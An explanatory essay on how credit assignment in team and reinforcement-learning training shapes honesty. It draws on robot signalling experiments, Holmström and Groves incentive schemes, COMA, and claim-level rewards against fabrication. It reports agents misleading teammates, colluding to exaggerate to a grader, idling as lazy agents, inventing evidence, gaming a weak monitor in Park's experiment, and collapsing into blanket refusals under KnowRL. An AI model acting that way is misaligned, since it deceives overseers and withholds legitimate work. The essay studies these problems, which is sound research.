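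The population never completely stopped flashing near the food. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so flashing beside the food attracted fewer rivals and selection against it weakened. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time, so a small sample could have overstated how often the population signalled food.

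Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, then tested five levels of relatedness from 0 to 1, with groups of eight robots, 30 runs at each level and individual selection throughout. To measure signal reliability, they took each robot that had not yet reached the food, ranked the four quarters of its field of view by how much blue light they contained, and calculated how well that ranking predicted the direction of the food. A score of 0 means the light gave no information about the direction, and 1 means it predicted the direction perfectly.

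Signals tended to be more reliable in groups of more closely related robots (a correlation of 0.58), and groups with more reliable signals collected more food (0.84). When the experimenters made the robots blind to blue light, relatedness no longer had a significant effect on performance, so the benefit came through the signals. Unrelated robots that could see the light did worse than the blind ones.

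How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were, and it did not correlate significantly with relatedness. Groups that flashed more performed better among clones (a correlation of 0.88) but worse among unrelated robots (−0.49), with no clear relation at the levels in between. Penalising the robots for emitting light made frequency a better guide, except at low relatedness. Biologists often use frequency as a stand-in for honesty, and Mitri and colleagues use animal examples to show why that can fail. Barn swallow chicks beg less intensely in a nest of siblings than in a mixed one, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives, and researchers interpret both patterns as honesty. For the same reason, counting the messages that AI agents exchange, or the problems they report, would not show whether the messages leave their readers better informed.

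### Are copies of a model like clones?

When a company runs ten copies of one model as a team, the copies share every weight, as clones share every gene. Hamilton noted that clones are the only relatives whose genes can be inferred almost certainly from an individual's own, allowing for mutation. In the robot experiments, clones evolved useful signals under individual selection, which seems to suggest that a team of copies would be honest even if each copy earned its own reward.

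That inference fails for ordinary gradient training. Suppose copy A can send a misleading message that gains A 1 point and loses copy B 2. Under individual reward, the update attributes A's gain to the message and B's loss to B's decision to believe it, so the shared network learns both to send such messages and to distrust them. Programs that learn poker by playing against copies of themselves also learn to bluff, although the players are as closely related as possible. Under team reward, the message receives 1 − 2 = −1 and becomes less likely. Selection among robots worked more like team reward, even when it scored robots individually, because it kept or discarded whole genomes. A genome that made a robot mislead its copies lowered their scores too.

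Moreover, relatedness measures how much more alike teammates are than agents on different teams, so it is zero if every agent in every team runs the same weights. The copies also have different prompts and see different information. The same weights can learn to report candidly when prompted to test software and to exaggerate when prompted to write it. Hamilton expected evolution to favour animals that adjust their behaviour to cues of relationship, and a prompt can supply much clearer cues than plumage or smell.

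Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze (2022), in *Incentivising cooperation by rewarding the weakest member*, draw another comparison between training and evolution, likening a single policy that controls a whole group to group selection and separate policies to inclusive fitness. In their experiment, four agents collected food on a grid, and the reward depended on the performance of the average, worst or best member. A single policy outperformed four separate ones under all three rewards. But that policy saw the whole grid and chose all four moves at once, from 256 combinations, so its agents had no need to communicate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether copies of a language model working in separate conversations, which do have information to share, would share it honestly.

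### Agents that learn from reward

Researchers began testing shared reward on learning agents several years before teams of language models became common. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao et al., 2018), two neural networks divided a set of items that each valued differently. They could make formal proposals and also exchange symbols with no fixed meaning, without penalty or commitment. Selfish agents learned to negotiate through proposals but made little use of the symbols. Prosocial agents, which shared their reward, learned to use the symbols to find good divisions.

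Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) qualified this apparent confirmation of the theory in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They trained a sender and a receiver with a bias between their goals, much as in Crawford and Sobel's model, and found that agents with partly conflicting interests could still learn to communicate, though less as the conflict grew. They also argued that selfish agents had failed to communicate in the negotiation game because communication did not benefit both sides. When they changed the game slightly, selfish agents communicated too. Fully shared reward is thus one way to make communication worthwhile for both agents, but partly shared interests can be enough.

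OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019, gave each of its five players (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. OpenAI called τ "team spirit" and raised it during training. Teammates' results count for less than the value of τ might suggest. At τ = 0.5, a player's own result has a weight of 0.6 and each teammate's has a weight of 0.1, or a sixth as much. At τ = 0.9, a teammate's result still has only 0.64 times the weight of the player's own, and the two are equal only when τ = 1. The players had no dedicated channel for messages, so their success is evidence about teamwork but not about honesty.

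In a more recent experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025, *Maynard Smith revisited*) had reinforcement-learning agents play the Sidney game, rewarding each with its own payoff plus the other's multiplied by their relatedness. In most cases the agents did not learn to beg honestly. The agent in need stayed silent, and the donor either gave the water anyway or kept it, depending on the payoffs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signals. Their result shows that sharing interests can remove the reason to speak along with the reason to lie. This was a hard test for honesty, however, because they report runs in which the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, and a donor facing the same state every time has nothing to learn from a signal.

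None of these learners was a language model, but the design of the robot experiment would transfer well to language models. Researchers could train teams with shared or separate weights, under individual or team reward, and compare all four combinations. They could also replace teammates' messages with blanks, which would be the equivalent of blinding the robots. If the receivers make better decisions with the blanks, the messages were misleading them.

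### What the argument needs

When random mixing makes groups similar, team reward has few differences to select on, as the four-agent example showed. For traits that vary independently between robots, the averages of ten unrelated robots vary only about a third as much as the averages of ten-clone colonies. This may help explain a result from Floreano and colleagues' controls. Without working lights, unrelated robots under colony selection collected less food than robots in any other combination of relatedness and selection level, and the experimenters attributed the differences to how efficiently selection worked. Colony selection prevented deception among unrelated robots, but it was a poor way of teaching them to find food. A large team trained on one shared score has a similar problem because each member's conduct barely changes the total, which also leaves room for free-riding.

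Shared interests can also preserve an inferior code. Among clones under colony selection, colonies that signalled at the food scored about 260 on average, compared with 197 for those that signalled at the poison. No run switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response would have ruined communication until the other changed to match. Three runs with clones under individual selection did switch to the better code, as did one with unrelated robots under colony selection, where the robots had used the poison signal much less consistently.

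The argument applies only to receivers who share the reward. Giving a team one score removes the bias between its members but not any bias between the team and its user. A code that informs teammates accurately can also mislead outsiders. For example, a robot that had learned to approach blue light in one colony would have headed for the poison in another.

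## The case for rewarding each member's own contribution

Suppose three agents research a question together. One finds the right document, one cites a source it never opened, and the third ignores the false citation and writes a correct answer. Under team reward, training makes everything the three agents did more likely, including the false citation. If the third agent had relied on the citation and answered wrongly, the agent that found the right document would have received the same penalty as the one that misled the team. Advocates of individual credit object to team reward because it hides who did what. These errors average out over enough attempts if false citations lower the score on average, but that can take a very large number of attempts, and other pressures can shape the agents' behaviour in the meantime.

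### Sharing a fixed sum

The economist Bengt Holmström gave the classic account of the problem in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). Suppose that working costs a member 4 and adds 12 to the team's earnings, which four members split equally. A member who works gets back only 3, less than the cost of 4. Each member therefore does better by idling, even though the team as a whole loses a net 8 for each one who idles. In a team of two, each member would get back 6, so both would work.

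Holmström proved that when effort can vary continuously and nobody can observe it, no rule that divides exactly what the team earns will make everyone work as much as they should. To give each of four members the full benefit of a little more work, the rule would have to pay out the same money four times. His remedy was an outsider who keeps the money when the team falls short. For example, the outsider could pay each member 12 if the team earns the full 48 and nothing otherwise, so a member who idled would save effort worth 4 but lose 12 in pay.

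### Why training is different

Reward in training is a number, so the program can give all four agents the full total as easily as a quarter of it. If an agent's work adds 12 to the total, its reward then rises by 12, and Holmström's reason for idling no longer applies. Even a quarter share is often harmless, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and quartering every reward doesn't change the advantages.

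Free-riding can return when an agent bears a penalty alone. For example, developers sometimes penalize long outputs. If each agent receives a quarter of the team's total, minus 4 for the length of its own work, it again gains 3 and loses 4 by doing the work. Giving each agent the full total or subtracting the length penalty from the team's total before sharing it would solve this.

Noise is harder to remove. Suppose each of the four agents works in a random half of the attempts. To learn that one agent's work raises the total, the training program has to detect a difference of 12, while the other three agents make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 10. In a team of 100, the difference is still 12 but the standard deviation is about 60, so the program needs 33 times as many attempts to measure the difference as precisely.

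Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, proved a related result for teams in which every member receives the average of all the members' rewards. As the team grows, that average approaches a constant, and the information it carries about any one member's actions falls to zero. If each member received the total instead, the reward would keep varying, but one member's actions would explain less and less of the variation.

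Their experiments also show why some sharing helps. In one game, agents earned reward by picking apples, which grew back only if an agent cleaned a nearby river. Cleaning earned nothing directly, so agents could learn its value more easily when they shared the reward from their teammates' apples. Teams of two or four did best. In the team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. In a simpler task, a lone agent reached 25% of the best possible reward and a pair reached 67%, with diminishing returns for larger teams.

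### Measuring one agent's effect

Counterfactual credit removes the noise. Its simplest form is the difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here G is the team's reward, a is the list of everyone's actions, a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's, and cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing, that replaces agent i's. In the example above, an agent that works gets 12 and one that idles gets 0, whether it has three teammates or 99. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent did, so the agent has the same incentives as under team reward, because any action that raises the team's reward raises its own by the same amount.

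The second term describes something that never happened, so researchers have to simulate or estimate it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this for language-model teams by removing one agent, leaving the others and the procedure unchanged, and crediting the removed agent with the difference in reward. *DAGent* (2026), which presents a system of research agents, points out that a true comparison would require running all the later agents again, because they have already read the removed agent's work.

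In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), Foerster and colleagues avoided the extra runs with a method called COMA. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward Q that will follow from any combination of actions. Agent i's advantage is then

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, b)

where s is the situation and b runs over all the actions that agent i could have taken. Suppose that a tester reports a bug half the time and hides it half the time, and that the critic predicts a team reward of 0.8 if it reports the bug and 0.3 if it hides it. The average is 0.55, so reporting gets an advantage of +0.25 and hiding gets −0.25.

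The subtracted average is called a baseline. A baseline b that doesn't depend on the agent's action doesn't change the expected gradient. Its contribution is the sum of π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) over all actions, which equals b times the gradient of the total probability, and that gradient is zero because the total is always 1. So with an accurate critic, COMA gives the agents the same goal as team reward, though it can make learning faster and steadier.

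Value decomposition takes another route. Sunehag and colleagues proposed value-decomposition networks in 2017, in which the predicted team reward is a sum with one term per agent:

Q_total = Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

One method estimates the team's value as a sum of terms, one for each agent. Training fits the sum to the team's reward, and each agent then picks the action that maximizes its own term. A later method, QMIX, allows more complicated combinations of the terms, provided that raising one agent's term never lowers the total.

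Both methods work poorly when the value of one agent's choice depends on another's. Suppose two agents each pick one of two codes at the same time, and the team earns 1 if the codes match and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the best-fitting sum predicts 0.5 for each, so neither code looks better. QMIX cannot represent this pattern either. Training may still settle on a code once chance has made it more common, as the evolved robots did. This matters for honesty because a message's value usually depends on how the receiver interprets it.

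### When truthful reports pay best

Theodore Groves showed in *Incentives in Teams* (1973) that a similar payment can make people report truthfully to a coordinator. Suppose a manager must choose between two plans for three departments. The first department gains 6 under plan A and nothing under plan B. The other two gain 4 and 3 under plan B and nothing under plan A. Plan B has the higher total gain, 7 to 6, but if each department keeps only its own gain, the first will claim that plan A is worth 10 to it.

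Groves would let each department keep its own gain and also pay it the sum of the gains that the others report. If the first department tells the truth, the manager chooses plan B, and the department gets 7, from a gain of 0 and a payment of 7. If it exaggerates, the manager chooses plan A, and it gets 6, from a gain of 6 and a payment of 0. Telling the truth is its best choice whatever the others report, because the manager picks the plan with the highest reported total, and that total equals what the department receives when its own report is true.

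The manager can also subtract any amount that doesn't depend on the department's own report, such as the 7 that the others would have gained without it. The department then gets 0 for the truth and −1 for exaggerating. This is a difference reward. The subtraction doesn't change which report is best for the department, so Groves's argument supports team reward as much as individual credit. Either way, the argument requires a coordinator who uses the reports to choose the best plan. A coordinator who halves every estimate could give a department a reason to double its own.

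The scheme also fails if departments exaggerate together. Suppose two departments would each gain 2 from plan A and a third would gain 7 from plan B. If the first two both claim 10, the manager chooses plan A. Each gets its own 2 plus the other's claimed 10, minus 10, the highest total that the other departments' claims reach for either plan. Both end up with 2 instead of the 0 they would get by reporting honestly, while the organisation gains 4 instead of 7. They profit because the manager pays based on claims. If the manager measured the actual gains and paid everyone the total, each would get 3 less by exaggerating.

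AI agents that share weights would learn to exaggerate together, without needing to agree on such a scheme. Like the manager, their grader can often measure the result only by reading what the team wrote.

### Contributions that nobody sees

Malenfant and Richards (2025), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether these methods can find a contribution that leaves no visible trace. Two agents shared a small grid with a single key and two locked doors, one for each agent. An agent earned 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earned another 1 once both doors were open, so the first to use the key had to drop it for the other. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it, and an agent that found the key could not tell whether its partner had left it there.

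They tried nine algorithms, including COMA, value-decomposition networks and QMIX, with ten runs of each. With all nine, the trained agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. COMA and the value-decomposition methods also did badly at getting agents to open their own doors. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open did not help.

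Malenfant and Richards then showed each agent its own last action, so that an agent with a memory could connect the eventual reward with having dropped the key. Agents trained with a plain policy gradient now succeeded far more often than random ones, though results varied widely between runs. COMA and QMIX still failed. In the first version of the task, COMA's agents had occasionally dropped the key, but Malenfant and Richards found that the counterfactual baseline made the training loss excessively negative. COMA's formula assigns credit correctly if the critic's predictions are correct, but the critic has little to learn from when the agents almost never complete the task.

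The task involved no messages, but some honest reports resemble the dropped key. If a tester warns that a change is unsafe and the writer abandons the change, the warning's only effect is to prevent a failure, so a method that credits visible contributions may give the tester no reward.

### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues introduced value decomposition partly to address what they called the "lazy agent" problem. When two agents learned from a shared reward, one sometimes learned something useful first. When the other then tried new actions, it mostly got in the way and lowered the team's score, so training taught it to do very little. This is free-riding, although the agent saved no effort by idling.

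Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that one of two language-model agents sharing the same weights became lazy during training. One agent planned how to solve a mathematics problem and the other did the reasoning. They took turns until they reached an answer, and both received credit for the final result. As training went on, the reasoning agent began to submit blanks or to copy and summarise the plan. The researchers measured its influence by hiding one of its turns from the model and recording how much the prediction of the next turn changed. This influence fell almost to zero. Accuracy on one mathematics test was 75.0% before this training and 74.4% after it.

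They traced the problem to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the exchange, so a turn in a two-turn exchange counts three times as much as a turn in a six-turn exchange. If both exchanges end in a correct answer, training reinforces the short one more strongly, and submitting blanks tends to shorten the exchange.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the formula favours short exchanges when both answers are wrong, but their own inequality implies the opposite, because the larger weight also increases the penalty on the short exchange. The division should favour short exchanges only when the team is doing better than average, and long ones when it is doing worse. Still, when they restored the division to their repaired system, its score on olympiad problems fell from 52.3% to 47.9%, so the division does seem harmful, perhaps partly for some other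 reason.

The repaired system drops the division and adds a bonus for turns that influence what follows. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewards it when this helps. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the team with a lazy member averaged 52.0% over seven mathematics tests, which was worse than the 55.1% of a single agent trained alone. The repaired team averaged 58.4%.

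Unlike a blank turn, a copied plan that passes for an independent check would give a false impression of how carefully the team had worked. The bonus for influence could also reward a convincing false message, because such a message changes what a teammate writes next. Only the reward for the final answer counts against it.

### Credit in teams of language models

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would train agents to coordinate instead of writing fixed roles for them by hand. Several research systems now do this, using a lead agent that assigns subtasks to sub-agents, which report back. The systems differ in how they credit the sub-agents.

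Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, gave its sub-agents no reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the company trained only the lead agent and kept the sub-agents frozen, because training them together was unstable and made it unclear which agent deserved credit. The lead agent's reward combined the result with smaller terms for working in parallel and for finishing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the weights on these extra terms changed during training. Freezing the sub-agents prevented them from learning to idle or mislead, but also from learning to report better.

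In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the lead agent and sub-agents together and gave them all the same advantage. They rejected more complex schemes because these might lead to reward hacking. However, they averaged the update over the number of agents so that a lead agent would gain nothing by creating sub-agents that didn't improve the answer.

*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) rewards its sub-agent with a weighted sum of three scores: one for a valid format, one for the correctness of the lead agent's answer, and one from a language model that grades how well the sub-agent did its subtask. The last score gives the sub-agent individual credit, but the sub-agent could also raise it by making its work look thorough.

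The closest evidence on honest reporting comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*. Their sub-agents searched the web and sent reports to a lead agent. During training, a separate language model judged each report, with access to the correct answer and to the pages that the sub-agent had retrieved. It labelled a report harmful if it confidently made a seriously misleading claim, for example by inventing evidence. Unsupported guesses and honest failures counted as neutral. The label then determined how much of the team's advantage A the sub-agent received:

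- helpful report: A if it is positive, otherwise 0
- neutral report: A
- harmful report: A if it is negative, otherwise 0

An accurate report in a failed attempt therefore escapes the penalty, and a misleading report in a successful attempt earns nothing. Wu and colleagues compared this rule with two alternatives, starting each time from the same model:

| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
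|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Lead agent only | 70.4% | 27.4% | 11.2% |
| Everyone, shared credit | 71.0% | 21.2% | 13.8% |
| Everyone, credit filtered by label | 73.5% | 31.5% | 9.9% |

Shared credit made the reports less useful, as critics of team reward would expect. But most of the change was a rise in neutral reports, from 60% to 65%. Harmful reports rose by only one percentage point, which could be chance. Filtered credit improved both figures, but the same judge labeled the reports by the same criteria in training and in the final measurement, so the sub-agents may partly have learned what that judge rates well. The gain in correct answers over the starting model was also only one point. The experiment did not measure what the sub-agents believed, so a harmful report may have been a sincere mistake.

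The filter depends on what the sub-agent wrote, so unlike a baseline, it changes the training objective as well as how noisy the updates are. It also relies on a judge that has the correct answer, which a grader of real research would lack.

### An experiment with a weak grader

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Park, compared ways of dividing credit when the grader is easy to fool. Three agents discussed programming problems in a chat that their instructions described as private. They all used the same eight-billion-parameter model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. A weaker three-billion-parameter model, the monitor, read the whole chat and the finished code and gave a score from 0 to 1. It never saw the tests that showed whether the code worked, and their results played no part in training.

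Park trained five teams under each of three rules. In one, every agent received the team's score. In the second, which Park calls COMA, an agent received the change in the monitor's score when the program replaced that agent's part of the chat with a new sample. In the third, the monitor graded each agent separately. Five single agents served as a comparison. After 240 training steps, Park tested them all on 50 new problems:

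| Credit rule | Problems solved | Monitor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The gap measures how far the monitor overestimated the code. It was 0.03 with counterfactual credit and 0.25 with team reward, a difference of about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference in problems solved, 0.60 against 0.50, is only one and a half times its standard error. More than half of the reduction in the gap comes from the monitor's lower score for the teams with counterfactual credit.

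Free-riding doesn't explain the result. When Park replaced one trained team member with the original model, the monitor's score changed by 0.03 or less under every rule. The monitor was poor at telling working code from failing code, giving them average scores of 0.73 and 0.61 across all conditions. In one case it praised the team's discussion and peer review and gave 0.8 to code that failed.

Park concludes that counterfactual credit is harder to game because it ties each agent's reward to its real effect. But the reward measures the agent's effect on the monitor's score, so an agent that fools the monitor gets full credit for doing so. And if the subtracted score were a proper baseline, the expected gradient would be the same as under team reward, so with enough training both rules should produce agents that are equally good at getting high scores from the monitor. Something else must have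 made the difference, and Park's description of the method suggests two possibilities.

The likelier one is a multiplication. Park first calculates the usual GRPO advantage from the team's score and then multiplies it by the agent's individual credit. Under counterfactual credit both numbers can be negative, and their product is then positive:

| | Agent raised the monitor's score | Agent lowered the monitor's score |
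|---|---|---|
| Attempt scored above the group's average | More likely | Less likely |
| Attempt scored below the group's average | Less likely | More likely |

The bottom row is backwards, because when an attempt goes badly, training discourages the agents that helped and reinforces those that did damage. If one agent's turn alone decided the score, the formula would on average reinforce each turn by roughly the square of its score's distance from the average, whether the score was above or below it. Suppose the monitor gives 0.8 to nine attempts in ten and 0.2 to the tenth. The average is 0.74, so the low score is nine times as far from it as the high one, and the low-scoring turn gets about 81 times as much reinforcement as a high-scoring one. Training this way would be bad at raising the monitor's score, which fits the 0.63 that these teams received.

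The multiplication may also explain why the other two rules gave the same gap. The team's score and the individual grades are never negative, so under both rules the sign of the team's advantage determines whether a turn becomes more or less likely. An agent with a poor grade in a successful attempt still gets reinforcement, but less. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about individual grades that could penalize an agent when its team does well.

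The second candidate is the way the program replaced an agent's turn. It left the other agents' later turns unchanged, although those turns had responded to the original message. The comparison score therefore still depends on what the agent first wrote, so it isn't a proper baseline. If an agent's warning leads a teammate to fix the code, the fix stays in place when the program replaces the warning, and the agent gets no credit for it. *DAGent* describes this problem, which would leave much of the value of honest messages between teammates uncredited.

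If Park's program calculated the group advantage from the individual credits, the multiplication problem disappears, but counterfactual credit could still have slowed or sped up learning by changing how noisy the updates were. Park tested the teams on new problems only after 120 and 240 steps, so we don't know how large the gap was before training. It would help to stop the team-reward runs when the monitor's score reached 0.63 and measure the gap then. If that gap were also close to 0.03, the counterfactual rule would have reduced gaming only by training the agents less effectively to please the monitor.

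## The case for rewarding small pieces of an answer

A single score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence is false, just as a team's score doesn't show which member misled the others. Some researchers think this is largely why models still fabricate after training. They want to reward each claim, reasoning step or even token separately.

### One invented sentence

Suppose a model writes four answers to the same question, each five sentences long, and the grader scores an answer by the share of its sentences that are true. GRPO then gives every word of an answer the same advantage:

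| Answer | True sentences | Invented sentences | Score | Advantage of every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | +1.41 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | −1.41 |

Answer A scores higher than the others, so training reinforces its invented sentence along with its four true ones. Training also makes D's two true sentences less likely. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a real case in which a model wrote a database query with one wrong column. The training method combined several rewards, including one for format, and credited the whole query, including the wrong column.

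As with team reward, such errors can average out over many attempts if the score is the fraction of sentences that are true, because adding an invented sentence to four true ones lowers the score from 1 to 0.8. Averaging doesn't help if the grader counts true sentences instead, because an invented sentence then doesn't lower the score, and a guess that happens to be right adds a point.

### How often bad passages earn credit

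Measurements from mathematics suggest that whole-answer credit seldom rewards a harmful passage and more often penalizes a helpful one. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, trained a model on school word problems. They sampled eight continuations from each of several points in a solution to see whether the passage between points had raised or lowered the chance of a correct result. About 1–5% of the passages in successful solutions had lowered it, and ordinary training would have rewarded them anyway. In failed solutions, 8–38% of the passages had raised the chance of success, and ordinary training would have penalized them.

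Eight continuations are a small sample. When Jia and colleagues compared estimates from eight continuations with estimates from 32, the direction of the change differed 7.7% of the time. The 1–5% could therefore be mostly sampling error.

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) masked individual passages in 1,467 solutions and measured how this changed the probability the model gave its own final answer. Masking raised this probability for 3.5% of the passages. About three quarters of these were in wrong solutions, where a passage that made the model less sure of its answer arguably did no harm. In correct solutions, the share of passages with this effect works out at about 4.9%. The passages were typically headings or repeated facts from the question, so training on them would reinforce clutter more than falsehood. Giving extra weight to the passages that mattered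 most raised accuracy by about one percentage point in mathematics but brought no consistent benefit in programming.

The better evidence on fabrication comes from *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which checked a model's answers to financial questions against the documents it had to use. On average, only 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were unsupported, yet almost 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an unsupported claim. If one wrong figure makes the whole answer fail, training also penalises a lot of accurate text, and the model can learn to write short, cautious answers.

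### The arithmetic of guessing

Right-or-wrong grading also encourages guessing, even when the whole answer is a single date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a model that guesses when unsure to a student guessing in an exam. If the model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and an admission of ignorance earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers this way. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests therefore rewards guessing.

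Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the question. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3, and the guess with a 20% chance earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

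Some training methods use the same idea. *TruthRL* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. KnowRL, another method, gives 2, 1 and −1. Each set of rewards implies a level of confidence above which answering pays better than abstaining:

| Reward scheme | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
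| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Kalai and colleagues, penalty of 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

The penalty also lets GRPO learn from a wrong guess. In the earlier group of eight answers, seven admitted ignorance and one guessed. When that guess was wrong, right-or-wrong grading produced no update. TruthRL's reward gives the wrong guess an advantage of −2.65 and each admission +0.38.

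These thresholds help only if the model has some sense of which questions it can answer. A model that can't tell, and is right less than two thirds of the time, gets the most reward under KnowRL by refusing every question. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce KnowRL in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, every run collapsed into refusals if they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the preliminary supervised training. Recovery is difficult because eight refusals all get the same score, which leaves GRPO with no differences to learn from.

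A run with both the preliminary stage and a different learning rate avoided the collapse. But the model that KnowRL's developers released still declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Its published accuracy rose partly because the measure excluded refusals.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a "hallucination rate." It takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that declines every question it can't answer to 100% for one that never declines.

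A model with a high rate can still give few wrong answers. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and has a rate of 60% gets 6% of all questions wrong, and so does one that answers 40% correctly and has a rate of 10%. We also can't tell from the rate why two models differ, because developers vary many things besides the reward for abstaining.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also give its best answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward this with a method called RLCR. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

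c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being correct is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p. For an answer with a 20% chance, stating 20% earns 0.04 on average, while claiming 90% earns −0.45. A model that reports its confidence accurately earns p² on average, so it still gains by finding a better answer.

When a logarithm replaced the square in a toy task, the model learned to give a deliberately invalid answer with a stated confidence of zero. Its confidence was almost perfectly accurate, but it never got an answer right. With the squared penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time. The invalid answer earned 0. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right would earn about −0.30 on average, and an honest answer beats a deliberately wrong one only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

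A single confidence score is of little use for a biography that contains dozens of claims, so Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to attach a confidence score to every claim. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, the model became overconfident about everything. As its accuracy improved, giving every claim high confidence was an easy way to increase its reward. GRPO also compares answers that contain different claims, so differences in content outweighed differences in calibration.

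They trained calibration and accuracy separately. First, they taught the model to prefer the better-calibrated of two answers that made the same claims with different confidence figures. Then they rewarded accuracy, applying the reward only to the tokens that stated claims and not to the confidence figures. A true claim added 0.4 to the score and a false one subtracted 0.6, so making a claim raised the expected score only if its chance of being true was above 60%.

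The share of correct claims in biographies rose from 45.7% to 65.9%. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy narrowed from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench, a broader test, but widened from 0.124 to 0.189 on biographies.

### Grading each claim or step

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues trained separate reward models for different kinds of error. One scored each sentence for factual mistakes, and another scored the complete answer for missing information.

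The same year, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the idea to mathematical reasoning. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or neutral, and the researchers used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step. When used to pick the best of many candidate solutions, it chose a correct one for 78% of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers. The researchers did not use the process reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

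Newer methods judge individual tokens. Li and colleagues use a language model to extract the factual claims from an answer and check each one against a supplied document. If an answer says that revenue fell by 11.4% and only the number is wrong, their method penalises the number and not the rest of the claim. Each wrong token gets an advantage of −1. The method then spreads an equal amount of positive credit over the tokens in supported claims, and all other tokens get 0.

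Suppose the invented sentence in answer A contains a false date of two tokens, and the true sentences contain 40 tokens of checkable fact. The date's tokens get −1 each and the 40 others get +0.05 each, which balances the penalty. An answer with no errors gets no advantage, so the model can't earn more by padding it with safe facts. Without the positive credit, the model made more unsupported claims and gave less information.

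Li and colleagues compared this method with two ways of scoring the whole answer, using the same language model to check the claims each time. These are the results of an eight-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, a general test of answers based on documents, and on the financial test:

| Reward | Fully supported answers, RAGTruth | Fully supported answers, finance | Information kept, RAGTruth | Information kept, finance |
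|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.4% | 34.6% | Reference | Reference |
| Whole answer, pass or fail | 89.8% | 90.2% | 55.6% | 39.1% |
| Whole answer, share of claims supported | 92.0% | 91.7% | 73.8% | 51.1% |
| Separate credit for tokens | 98.4% | 92.5% | 71.1% | 57.9% |

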